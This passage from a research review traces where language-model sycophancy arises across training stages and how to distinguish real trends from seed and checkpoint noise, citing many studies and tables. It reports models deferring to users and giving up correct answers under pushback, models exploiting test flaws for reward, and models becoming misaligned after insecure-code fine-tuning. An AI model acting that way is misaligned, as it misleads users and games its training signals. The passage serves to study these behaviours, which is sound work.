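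*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) found the same thing with nearly the same measures in 56 models of 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. On identical questions, instruction tuning lowered the flip rate from 23.3% to 16.3%. It raised the median gap by 10.75 logits but also raised the push by 2.67 logits. The trained models' gaps were also 3.9 times as spread out as the base models', so a logit represents a smaller change for them. Dividing each push by the spread of that model's gaps left no clear difference between base and trained models. Both figures are worth reporting, because logits are the right unit for predicting flips and the adjusted figure is better for judging whether training changed how much weight a model gives to its user.

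De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, using for each model the kind of pressure that flipped it most. The tuned model was more robust in 17 pairs, and five of the six exceptions were pairs of models with 4 billion parameters or fewer.

### Deference and capitulation in base models

Yao and colleagues found deference in every base model, and it depended on who made the claim. For example, a professor's statement moved these models more than the same statement from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". They compared ten such pairs of sentences in each lineage and dataset, and in 196 of 200 cases the released assistant ranked the two sentences in the same order as its base model.

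Some of this push has little to do with deference, because a letter that has just appeared in the prompt becomes more probable as an answer. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses no answer, produced between 50% and 100% as much push as the professor's statement. The user's opinion added only about one logit to this effect in the base models. It added two to four logits in the released OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral assistants, and about as much in the Llama assistants as in their base models. The assistants in all five lineages therefore inherited deference from their base models, and post-training strengthened it in three of them.

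This also shows why the choice of control sentence matters. De Marez and colleagues used controls that described the user, for instance as a child or a professor, and these flipped fewer than 1% of answers. But none of these controls mentioned an answer option, so they could not measure the effect of merely mentioning one.

Yao and colleagues measured capitulation by letting the model answer and then replying, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The Llama and Mistral base models gave up at most 20% of their correct answers in any of the five firmness groups, and almost none in the firmest. Qwen2.5's base model exceeded 20% in its two loosest groups. The OLMo 2 base model has no result because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. Released assistants gave up more than half of their loosely held answers, and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. At equal firmness,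 every post-trained checkpoint capitulated more often than its base model.

Base models can still give in to pressure in conversation. When the user's reply named a different answer, the Llama base model switched to it about half the time, no matter how firm it had been. Yao and colleagues also cite Genadi and colleagues (2026), who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned about half of their answers after a bare challenge. The finding that models don't capitulate before post-training may therefore hold only for some models and test formats.

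### How a chat format can hide deference

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, came to a different conclusion about deference, namely that post-training largely produces a model's susceptibility to misleading cues. They gave each base model exactly the same prompts as its assistant, with misleading cues such as a suggested answer or an irrelevant fact about a wrong option. They then counted the questions on which a cue turned a right answer into the wrong one it pointed to. The Llama 3.1 assistant flipped on about 5,950 questions and its base model on 11. In three other families, the base model had less than 4% as many flips as the assistant. Only Qwen2.5 differed, with 5,580 flips for the base model and about 3,680 for the assistant.

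A model can only flip on a question that it first answers correctly, though, and a count of flips doesn't show how many such questions there were. A few months later, three of the same researchers found in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) that four of six base models answered only 11% to 16% of questions correctly in a chat format, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They then gave the base and trained models the questions as plain text ending in an answer marker. The table shows how often each model switched to the cued wrong answer on questions that both models in the pair answered correctly without a cue.

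| Model | Plain text: base | Plain text: assistant | Chat format: base | Chat format: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 70% | 62% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71% | 25% | 2% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 58% | 0% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 19% | 46% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25% | 8% | 20% | 15% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33% | 43% | 19% | 77% |

In the chat format, post-training seems to add deference in four of the six models, but each of those four comparisons uses only 31 to 51 questions. In plain text, the increase remains only in OLMo 2, and it is no longer statistically significant when the score is based on the text the model writes.

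The Llama base model's results varied widely with the format, even though its weights stayed the same. In plain text it answered 183 of 383 questions correctly and followed the cue on 77% of those. In the chat format it answered 11 correctly and never followed the cue. With eight turns of ordinary dialogue before each question, it answered 97 correctly and followed the cue on 46% of those.

Gupta and colleagues found a similar effect after fine-tuning the same base model on only about 200 ordinary assistant examples, which contained no cues and so did not reward agreeing with one. They tested the model in the chat format, on questions chosen because the Llama assistant flips on them. The share of cued answers rose from about 21% to between 86% and 94%, compared with 80% for the Tülu 3 checkpoint, which had trained on 939,000 examples. A neutral baseline for deference in a chat format can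 therefore include a large increase between a base model and its SFT checkpoint, because the model has learned to answer in that format.

Yao and colleagues avoided most of this problem by starting the assistant's turn with "Answer:", so the base model only had to supply a letter, even in a chat format. Switching formats changed the base models' median lead by less than half a logit, except in Llama, where the lead fell by up to 1.3 logits. This probably explains much of their disagreement with the July paper.

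### Choices in designing the test

A tester has to choose a prompt format for both models, and plain text can put the assistant at a disadvantage. Yao and colleagues found that the Mistral assistant's lead was 5 to 8 logits in plain text but 14 to 16 in its own chat format. The safest approach is to run both models in both formats and report their accuracy on prompts where the user makes no claim. If accuracy drops sharply in one format, the sycophancy score from that format means little. If accuracy holds but the difference between the models changes sign, the result depends on the format and not only on training.

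The tester can read the model's answer from the probabilities of the option letters or let the model write its answer. Reading the probabilities takes little compute and shows small shifts, but it covers only the letters, even if the model was about to write something else. In a check on 40 questions, the most probable letter matched the written answer of the Gemma 2 2B base model only 56% of the time, because the model often began with a new line. In Yao and colleagues' test, the two methods agreed at least 98.5% of the time for nearly every checkpoint. Generating full answers to a sample of questions with each checkpoint will reveal any such mismatch.

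Reading a single letter also leaves out any reasoning that would have come before it. Gupta and colleagues found that when Tülu 3 8B reasoned first, the share of arithmetic answers it changed to match a cue fell from 84% to 10%. On knowledge questions, the share fell only from 92% to 64%. A single-letter test may therefore exaggerate the sycophancy of an assistant that normally reasons before it answers.

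Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, but researchers can estimate firmness by asking the same question repeatedly. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, drew 21 answers from commercial models to each of 240 moral questions. A mildly worded opposing opinion had an effect about 40 percentage points larger on questions where the answers were split than on questions where all 21 agreed. This estimate of firmness is coarse because a model that gives the same answer 21 times may still have up to a 13% chance of giving the other one.

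For open-ended replies, the tester needs an automated judge, usually another language model, to decide whether the model gave in. An assistant might write, "You may be right, but I still think it's Canberra," while a base model might change its answer and then invent the user's next message. If the judge makes more mistakes with one style than with the other, the difference will look like an effect of training. The tester can check for this by labeling some replies from each checkpoint by hand and comparing the judge's error rates.

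Fixed options remove the need for a judge but can introduce bias. In Huang and Zhang's tests, pushback made models more likely to answer "no" to a yes/no question, regardless of the question. They corrected for this by asking both whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, since a consistent model answers "yes" to exactly one. Results from fixed options may also not apply to ordinary conversation. In the Gemma 2 2B assistant, Gupta and colleagues reset a few attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) to the state they have without the cue. This undid 80% of flips on multiple-choice questions but only 16% on open ones, which suggests that the two tests measure partly different processes.

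Tests of capitulation also need a first answer for the user to object to. If each model gives its own, the transcripts differ between checkpoints, and so do the questions each model gets right. Huang and Cai avoid this in a companion study of 741 checkpoints by planting the same answer in every transcript. But a model may drop a planted answer because it never favored it. Huang and Zhang replaced each model's usual answer with one it gave only occasionally. After an opposing opinion, nine of ten models returned to their usual answer 33 to 77 percentage points more often than without one, almost regardless of what the user's line said. Planting each possible answer in turn can detect this problem. If the model always moves toward the same answer, the test is measuring the model's own preference.

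Some answers change even when nobody objects. Huang and Zhang therefore ran every conversation a second time with the objection deleted and the request for a new answer left in, and calculated

effect of the objection = change rate with the objection − change rate without it.

In some tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 26% of its answers without any objection. If a model like that changed 30% of its answers after an objection, the objection would account for only 4 percentage points. A control without the objection is just as important for a base model, which may change its answer in the second turn because it has lost track of the format.

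The wording of the objection affects which models look sycophantic. Huang and Zhang compared lines in which the user stated the opposite opinion with lines that only questioned the answer. When models replied in free text, their rankings under the two kinds of line were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini moved by 38 percentage points after a fairly confident opinion but by only 5 after a hedged challenge. A test using one kind of line could therefore show a large change from training when the other kind would show almost none in the same checkpoints.

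## Comparing checkpoints from one training stage to the next

If a test works on both base models and assistants, researchers can also run it on the checkpoints in between. They keep the questions, prompt format and scoring rule fixed and test every released checkpoint in a lineage, which is the sequence of checkpoints from one base model to one released assistant. They then attribute each change in the behavior rate to the stage in which it occurred. This procedure uses the simplest neutral baseline, which assumes that the behavior would not have changed without selection.

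Few developers release the checkpoints needed for this comparison. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, gathered 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, but for Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B they had only the base model and the final assistant, so all of their post-training counts as one stage. OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3 have public checkpoints from early pretraining to release. Tülu 3 has one for each post-training stage. The Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus and IFM's K2-Horizon have many pretraining checkpoints but are missing some later ones. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 also come with most of their training data. Tülu 3 comes with its post-training data, but the pretraining text of its base model, Llama 3.1, is not public.

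### Three recipes on three benchmarks

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to preference training without testing earlier stages. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) runs three published benchmarks on each training stage of Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B.

SycEval measures how often a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one under pressure. It uses 500 math problems and 500 medical questions. When a model answered correctly, GPT-5.5 generated a wrong answer and support for it. The user then asserted that answer in four ways: plainly, as an expert, with an explanation, and with a made-up citation. Each version was presented once as a reply to the model's answer and once as a note before the question. The score therefore combines cases where the model gave up an answer it had just stated with cases where it followed a suggestion made before it answered.

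The opinion benchmark uses the biographies from Perez and colleagues' 2022 tests and counts how often the model takes the user's side, with 50% as the neutral point. ELEPHANT consists mostly of requests for personal advice. A judge model checks whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids giving direct guidance, or accepts the user's assumptions. These are the scores for Olmo 3:

| Benchmark | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
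|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

In all nine comparisons (three models on three benchmarks), the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Olmo 3's score rose on all three benchmarks, and Tülu 3's rose on opinions. SmolLM3, which used a relative of DPO called APO, had no increase on any benchmark. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT establish most of a model's sycophancy and that preference training has a secondary role.

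The results show that a model can become very sycophantic before any preference training of its own, but the 92% figure understates the importance of the preference stage. Tülu 3's opinion score was 72.1% for the base model, 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO, and the 92% figure is the SFT score divided by the DPO score. A model that ignored the user entirely would score 50%, which is 54% of the DPO score. On the log-odds scale, where a given reward gap has the same effect at any starting rate, SFT added 0.77 and DPO added 0.72, so the two stages contributed about equally.

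Averaging also hides some of DPO's effects. One part of ELEPHANT uses Reddit posts where other users judged the author to be in the wrong. Between Olmo 3's SFT and DPO checkpoints, the share of replies validating the author's feelings rose from 74% to 88% and the share avoiding direct guidance rose from 66% to 84%, but the share accepting the author's account of the situation fell from 88% to 70%. The ELEPHANT scores in the table include only the validation figure for these posts, averaged with three scores from other parts of the benchmark.

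The large rise in ELEPHANT scores at SFT also calls for caution. Many of the base models' replies were incoherent, so their scores are based on only the 15% to 48% that a judge model found usable, while nearly all of the post-trained checkpoints' replies were usable. Some of the rise may come from the model learning to reply like an assistant, since assistants normally validate people's feelings when giving advice.

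### When a checkpoint is missing

Leaving out an intermediate checkpoint can make a change appear to come from the wrong stage. Yang and colleagues measured SmolLM3's SycEval score at 65.9% for the base model, 24.5% for a mid-training checkpoint, and 53.4% after SFT. SFT more than doubled the rate, but comparing only the base model with the SFT checkpoint would suggest that SFT lowered it by 12.5 points.

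The opinion scores would have been misleading in a different way. They rose from 71.4% in the base model to 91.8% after SFT, but the mid-training checkpoint had already reached 96.1%, so the whole increase came before SFT. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because the mid-training checkpoint includes its reasoning in its answers, which makes its scores hard to compare with the others. Even so, a researcher with only the base and SFT checkpoints would have attributed both changes to SFT.

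A lineage can also branch. Hugging Face made the final SmolLM3 by averaging the weights of the preference-trained model with those of a checkpoint specialized in long documents. This step involved no training, but the model's SycEval score fell from 48.0% to 42.6%.

### Scoring the training data

A change between two checkpoints does not show which data caused it. Yang and colleagues therefore used the final models' activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes each token, to look for sycophancy in each stage's training data.

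They took 450 of the opinion prompts and completed each one twice, with the answer that agreed with the user and with the answer that disagreed. At a chosen layer of the network, they calculated

sycophancy direction = average of (activations for the agreeing answer − activations for the disagreeing answer).

To check whether the direction affects behavior, they added it to the activations while the model answered 20 new prompts, such as a request to praise a bad wedding toast. A judge model's sycophancy rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3. For Olmo 3 it rose only from 27 to 28, although adding the direction at a different layer had a somewhat larger effect.

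They then passed samples of training data through each model and measured how far the activations lay along the direction, with zero as the average for that model's data. In Olmo 3, pretraining text scored −0.077, mid-training text −0.021, SFT responses +0.052 and the chosen responses in the preference data +0.066. In SmolLM3, SFT and preference data scored the same, and in Tülu 3, SFT data scored higher. Because SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, depending on the model, the researchers infer that most of the exposure to sycophantic data happened during SFT. In every model family, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets.

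Yang and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and not causal, because a text can activate the direction without teaching the model to agree with anyone. For example, the highest-scoring dataset for Olmo 3 consists of math word problems. In a typical one, a farmer named Mr. Johnson doubts a news report about the weight of cows and decides to weigh his own. The researchers noticed that high-scoring datasets tend to contain named people and words like "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly represent a friendly tone. When they added a large amount of the direction, models also leaned toward the answer "Agree" even where siding with the user meant choosing "Disagree".

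Counting examples is a poor way to compare SFT with DPO, because SFT imitates a single response and DPO learns from the difference between two. Tülu 3's chosen responses scored close to zero on average but 0.021 higher than the rejected ones, and chosen responses also scored higher in the other two families. If the direction does represent sycophancy, all three preference datasets favored more sycophantic responses, including those of the two models whose scores mostly did not rise.

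### How much a model yields, and on which questions

Huang and Cai followed sycophancy in finer steps, using 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. Their main test used 240 short moral accounts. In one, the narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly peanut allergy. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict, running each account once with "wrong" and once with "acceptable", so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict without naming another, or wrote a neutral line about having looked at the question again that evening. The model then gave a second verdict, which the researchers read from its probabilities for the two words.

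They measured capitulation as the probability of switching after an opposing opinion minus the probability of switching after the neutral line, averaged over the accounts.

In Olmo 3 7B, the difference between how often the model switched its verdict after an opposing opinion and after the neutral line rose from 0.24 at the end of the first pretraining stage to 0.59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training, when instructions entered the data. Switching after an opposing opinion rose from about 70% to 91%, while switching after the neutral line fell from 46% to about 32%. Because the model also became better at keeping its verdict when nobody objected, part of the increase may reflect the model learning how a conversation works.

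Other lineages developed differently. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at its first public checkpoint and showed no clear trend over the next 52. Apertus 8B yielded little throughout pretraining, even though its data included some instruction-style text, and its yielding rose from 0.10 to 0.27 at SFT. Across 29 lineages, the median change from base model to final assistant was 0.11, with yielding rising in some and falling in others. In most of them, the base model already yielded to some degree, and post-training adjusted how much.

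The average doesn't show which questions a model yields on, so this may not be the straightforward inheritance it looks like. Suppose a model yields on 40 of 100 questions before post-training and on 40 afterwards. If only 16 questions are in both sets, the overlap is no larger than chance would produce, and knowing which questions the base model yielded on would not help predict which ones the assistant yields on.

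Huang and Cai call the record of how much a model yields on each question its item map. They tested how well an earlier checkpoint's map predicts that of the final assistant. Two checkpoints could have similar maps just because both hold the same verdicts weakly, so the researchers first made a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's responses without pressure. They then added its map and calculated

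share of remaining error removed = 1 − (error with the map / error without the map).

For Tülu 3 8B, the Llama 3.1 base model's map removed 3% of the remaining error, the SFT checkpoint's map removed 44%, and the DPO checkpoint's map removed 85%. Among siblings, which are assistants that other developers trained from the same base, the best map removed 19%. In the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the probability of switching from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, one of these siblings, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own Llama assistant.

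The DPO checkpoint predicts well, as expected, since only one training stage separates it from the final model. The base model's low figure is more informative, and it is typical: the median across 29 lineages was also 3%. Noise in base models' maps could also produce low figures, and some of these maps change with the prompt format. But the Olmo 3 7B base model's map did have predictive value for five experimental versions that went directly from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT. For these, it removed between 33% and 94% of the remaining error in a form of the test that kept the different user lines separate. The Olmo 3 base model thus had a measurable pattern that could survive reinforcement learning, and the routes through SFT and DPO largely replaced it.

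An inherited average can therefore hide a new pattern, which matters to a developer who wants to find the questions on which a model gives in most. For Tülu 3 70B, a list made from its own DPO checkpoint was 90% correct, while one made from a sibling was 50% correct and a random list would have been 20% correct. The new pattern is not in itself evidence of selection. Huang and Cai compared different recipes but did not repeat any recipe with different random seeds, so drift might have produced some of the pattern.

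### Why studies disagree about capitulation in base models

Yao and colleagues explain much of the disagreement about the origin of sycophancy by separating deference from capitulation. Studies that found sycophancy in base models had mostly tested for deference by placing the user's view in the prompt, while studies that attributed it to post-training had often tested for capitulation by challenging assistants in conversation. Both findings could be correct for the behavior measured. But Huang and Cai found both behaviors before post-training in most lineages, so the distinction does not fully explain the disagreement.

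A large part of the remaining disagreement comes from what the user says. Yao and colleagues found that the Llama base model mostly kept its answer after a bare challenge but switched far more often when the user named an alternative. Every rebuttal in SycEval includes a wrong answer, and most add an argument or a claim of authority, which helps explain why base models in that test dropped 59% to 78% of their correct answers. Huang and Cai found the same contrast within a single lineage. For Olmo 3 7B, "Are you sure?" caused almost no more switching than the neutral line.

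Another reason is that some tests, including SycEval, do not subtract the answers that base models change without any objection. In Olmo 3's early checkpoint, for example, 46% of answers switched after the neutral line. SycEval's high scores for base models therefore probably include answers that would have changed anyway.

The term "base model" also covers models with very different training. Olmo 3 7B did not capitulate to bare challenges 2,000 steps into mid-training, but at 4,000 steps such challenges raised switching by 17 points. Whether its base model capitulates therefore depends on whether it is tested before or after it has seen instructions. Base models from different lineages also differ. On factual claims, an opposing opinion raised switching by 39 points in the Olmo 3 7B base model but by only 6 in the Llama 3.1 8B base model.

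The evidence fits together reasonably well if base models often adopt an answer the user supplies but seldom abandon one merely because the user doubts it, with more exceptions among models that saw instructions before post-training. The same distinction may explain why DPO more than doubled capitulation in Blank and colleagues' test of Olmo 3 but added only 3.3 points on SycEval. Some challenges in Blank and colleagues' test, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", supply no alternative answer.

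Yao and colleagues, Blank and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues used different tests on Tülu 3, and all found less capitulation after DPO than after SFT. But the effect of preference training on sycophancy varies between recipes, so a result from one recipe is weak evidence about another.

### What a stage comparison cannot show

A behavior can become more common during a stage even if the stage's reward didn't favor it. Some stages have no reward. Olmo 3's jump in mid-training happened while the model was only learning to predict text. Even when a stage has a reward, something else may have caused the increase. Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most during RLVR, by 11.7 points, but there is no obvious reason why rewarding correct answers to math problems would encourage a model to share a user's politics. Some other part of the reward may have favored agreement, or agreement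 may have increased as a side effect of a rewarded change in style. Update bias or drift could also explain the increase.

A new stage usually differs from the previous one in its data, training objective and settings. Huang and Cai therefore say that they can locate changes but cannot isolate which of these differences caused them. Measuring control behaviors on the same checkpoints helps show whether sycophancy changed unusually much, but it does not isolate the cause either.

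An unchanged rate is just as ambiguous, because one reward can suppress a behavior that another encourages, as OpenAI thought had happened in GPT-4o before the update. Suppose a reward based on users' ratings would raise agreement from 40% to 64% on its own, but a reward for accuracy lowers the log-odds of agreement by the same amount. The rate stays at 40%, so comparing the checkpoints shows no effect.

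Changes can also cancel out within a benchmark. Olmo 3's SycEval score rose slightly during DPO, but it rose 6.6 points on math problems and fell 4.5 points on medical questions. Math problems made up about two thirds of the scored answers. If they had made up about 40%, the total would hardly have changed.

The order of the training stages affects which one appears to have caused a behavior. SmolLM3's agreement with users' opinions was 91.8% both before and after preference training. The preference data may have had no effect on agreement, or SFT may already have raised agreement to about the level that the preference data favored. In the second case, preference training could have produced the same behavior in a model without SFT. The checkpoints cannot distinguish these possibilities because they record only one order of training.

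### Traits inherited from earlier chatbots

An inherited behavior may still result from selection in another model. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, much chatbot output has appeared on the web and in the text that developers collect for pretraining. If human raters rewarded an early chatbot for agreeing with them, a later base model could learn from its transcripts that assistants agree with users. Preference training might then leave the behavior unchanged, because the later model already agrees about as much as raters like. Someone comparing that model's checkpoints would trace the behavior to pretraining and miss that human preferences had caused it.

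Developers also add model-written text deliberately. The mid-training data that Yang and colleagues examined for Olmo 3 includes reasoning written by Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ, as well as the Tülu 3 SFT examples converted to plain text. In all three model families they studied, much of the SFT data came from advanced models that had already been through preference training. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot trace the influence of that earlier training. This weakens their argument that developers' choices of data are more to blame than human preferences, because human preferences may have reached the new model through those choices.

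As a preliminary check, they scored human-written Reddit replies along their sycophancy direction. The replies scored lower than both the SFT data and the preference data. When replies were compared in pairs, the one Reddit users preferred scored higher only 52% to 53% of the time, which offers little support for the idea that people strongly favor sycophantic text. However, human replies differ in style from model-written ones, which affects their overall scores, and people voting on Reddit may not want the same things as people rating a chatbot that is talking to them.

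Older models provide better evidence. Anthropic's models in Perez and colleagues' 2022 study and Google's PaLM base models were trained before ChatGPT existed, and both showed some deference, so ChatGPT transcripts cannot be the only source of it. The checkpoints of a base model trained in 2026 cannot show how much of its deference comes from ordinary human writing and how much from earlier chatbots. Separating the two would require comparing it with a similar model whose training text contained no chatbot output.

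## Telling a trend from random variation between runs and checkpoints

In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Olmo 3's SycEval score rose from 60.5% to 63.8% during DPO. DPO may have caused the increase, but it could also be chance. Other test questions would have given slightly different scores, another random seed would have produced a slightly different model, and a checkpoint from a few hundred steps earlier might have scored higher or lower. These sources of noise need different remedies, so it helps to measure them separately.

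### A limited number of test questions

Suppose a model agrees with the user on 40% of 500 questions drawn from a large pool. The standard error of that rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.4 × 0.6/500) = 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points, so the rate for the whole pool is probably between 36% and 44%. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. *TLA-Prover* (2026), which describes a model trained to write formal specifications, reports that an early test had only six items and a standard error of about 20 points. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, mentions a ranking based on 36 samples that changed when the test grew to 500.

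The n in the formula should be the number of independent questions. SycEval tests each question with eight versions of the user's claim, and eight answers to one question carry less information than answers to eight different questions.

If two checkpoints each answer a different set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points. Giving both the same questions usually reduces it, because only the questions where the model's behavior changed contribute. If 30 of the 500 change from disagreement to agreement and 10 change the other way, the agreement rate rises by 4 points with a standard error of about √(30 + 10)/500, or 1.3 points.

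Even an unchanged model can give different answers when it is run twice on the same problems. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B twice on 200 math problems with no further training, always choosing the most probable next token. Nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. The main cause was batching, where a server processes several requests together, which slightly changes the results of the arithmetic. When the researchers drew 128 answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if most were right, only one problem's result changed.

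One recommended check is to run a frozen model through the whole evaluation to see how much change appears without training. A single comparison of the frozen model with itself isn't enough. In one such comparison, no problem went from zero correct answers in 128 tries to two or more, but over 110 comparisons, an average of 5.8% of the previously unsolved problems did.

### The random seed

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. It determines the random draws in training, including the starting values of any newly added weights. More test questions don't reduce the variation between seeds, because they only measure one finished model more precisely. If the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the error of a single run as an estimate of the recipe's usual result is

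√(σ² + p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the standard deviation between runs, σ, is 4 points and the rate is 40%. The standard error of the rate measured from one run is 4.6 points with 500 questions and still 4.0 points with 50,000. Averaging four runs, each tested on a different 500 questions, lowers it to 2.3 points.

Published error bars often leave out σ. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) uses one seed for each of its 104 combinations of model and fine-tuning data, and notes that its uncertainty estimates don't capture the full variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with only the seed changed and found that the variation from training was roughly twice the error from the test's limited size.

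Researchers ran into this problem earlier with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that BERT's scores varied considerably between fine-tuning runs that differed only in the random seed, and that the best of many runs did much better than a typical one. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) released 25 versions of BERT, pretrained with different starting weights and data orders, and a statistical method for including that variation in error estimates.

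van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did the same for models that generate text. They compared ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two of the 50 runs, both of which had sudden spikes in training loss. Individual answers were much less stable. Agreement between seeds, measured by Cohen's κ, was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On four-option questions with answers spread evenly over the options, a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option about 63% of the time.

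Seed variation of this kind may explain some of the new item maps that Huang and Cai found after post-training, but the PolyPythias models are small and the measurements concern pretraining.

An effect's direction can also vary less between runs than its size. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage in pretraining when models do worse than chance on a task with a repeated name. The dip occurred in all nine of the 160-million-parameter PolyPythias runs tested, but the lowest accuracy in each run ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%.

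Fixing only one source of randomness does little to reduce the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained groups of five models and found a standard deviation in loss of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the data order varied.

### Seed variation in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

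How much the seed matters after pretraining depends heavily on the training recipe and the behavior. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) found in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* that changing the fine-tuning seed affected both average scores and individual predictions on standard language tests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning always made models substantially more harmful, but in the most extreme case a small Llama model's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

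When effects are smaller, whether a researcher reports the behavior at all can depend on the seed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task such as writing insecure code becomes harmful on unrelated prompts. They trained 12 open models with two seeds each and compared them with models trained on secure code. The effect was statistically significant with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three others. For Llama 3.1 70B, the insecure-code model scored 0.99 points lower than its control on a ten-point alignment scale with one seed and 2.06 points lower with the other. Only the second difference was significant, but both were in the same direction, so the runs are weaker evidence of disagreement than labeling the effect "present" in one and "absent" in the other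 would suggest.

In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, even the direction of the effect varied between runs. They trained a model on those of its own solutions that agreed with the majority of its answers, and accuracy changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points in three runs. When they instead kept solutions that matched the known correct answer, accuracy rose by 5.6 to 6.9 points in every run. They recommend using at least three seeds.

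Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation because the model learns from responses it happens to sample. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 runs in which models could earn reward on coding problems by exploiting a flaw in the tests. They measured the step at which at least half of the responses exploited the flaw. For eight recipes with ten runs each, they used the median step from five runs to predict the median from the other five, and the prediction was off by 24% on average.

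Other results vary less between runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning on code with three seeds and found standard deviations in accuracy of up to about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. But one rate in its breakdown of failures had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, so stable accuracy doesn't guarantee that other behaviors are as stable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that variation between five fine-tuning runs was small compared with the effects it studied, which were typically 30 to 60 points.

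Sycophancy therefore has no standard σ. Olmo 3's 3.3-point rise during DPO is about as large as the changes that seeds alone produced in some of these studies. Its 11.7-point rise in agreement with users' opinions during RLVR is harder to explain by seed variation. Yang and colleagues tested only the one released run, so their data can't show whether either rise was due to the seed.

### Neighboring checkpoints

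A model's score also varies within a run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on a science test spanned a range of 1.7 points during the last 30 checkpoints of one-billion-parameter models. Scores on some tests change little with the choice of questions but a good deal from one checkpoint to the next.

Variation between a run's late checkpoints can indicate, without more runs, which tests are likely to vary between seeds. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Tests whose scores moved more between late checkpoints also tended to vary more between those models, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. Checkpoint variation can help identify noisy tests, but it doesn't replace repeated runs, because one run can settle at 30% and another at 40% with little movement in either. Heineman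 and colleagues also studied pretraining and tests of ability, so the relationship may not hold for sycophancy after preference training.

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints reduces this noise. Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. Averaging raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3%.

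### The frequency increment test

Several checkpoints from one run can also show whether a behavior rose steadily or merely ended higher. Feder, Kryazhimskiy and Plotkin (2013), in *Identifying Signatures of Selection in Genetic Time Series*, developed a test for this when biologists don't know the size of a population. A large change in a gene's frequency could then mean strong selection or a small population with strong drift. Their frequency increment test therefore looks at how consistent the changes are. It first rescales each one:

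Y = (new frequency − old frequency) / √(2v(1 − v) × elapsed time),

where v is the old frequency. The denominator is needed because drift moves a frequency further when it is near 50% and when more time passes. Under Wright–Fisher drift, the rescaled changes are independent and approximately normal, with a mean of zero and equal variance, provided the frequency stays well away from 0 and 1. A t-test then checks whether their mean differs from zero:

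t = mean of Y / (standard deviation of Y / √L),

where L is the number of changes and the test has L − 1 degrees of freedom. The unknown population size affects only the variance, which the test estimates from the data.

Using this test on model checkpoints is an adaptation, and the numbers below are invented. In each of two runs, agreement with users rises from 20% to 41% over six equally spaced checkpoints.

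| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
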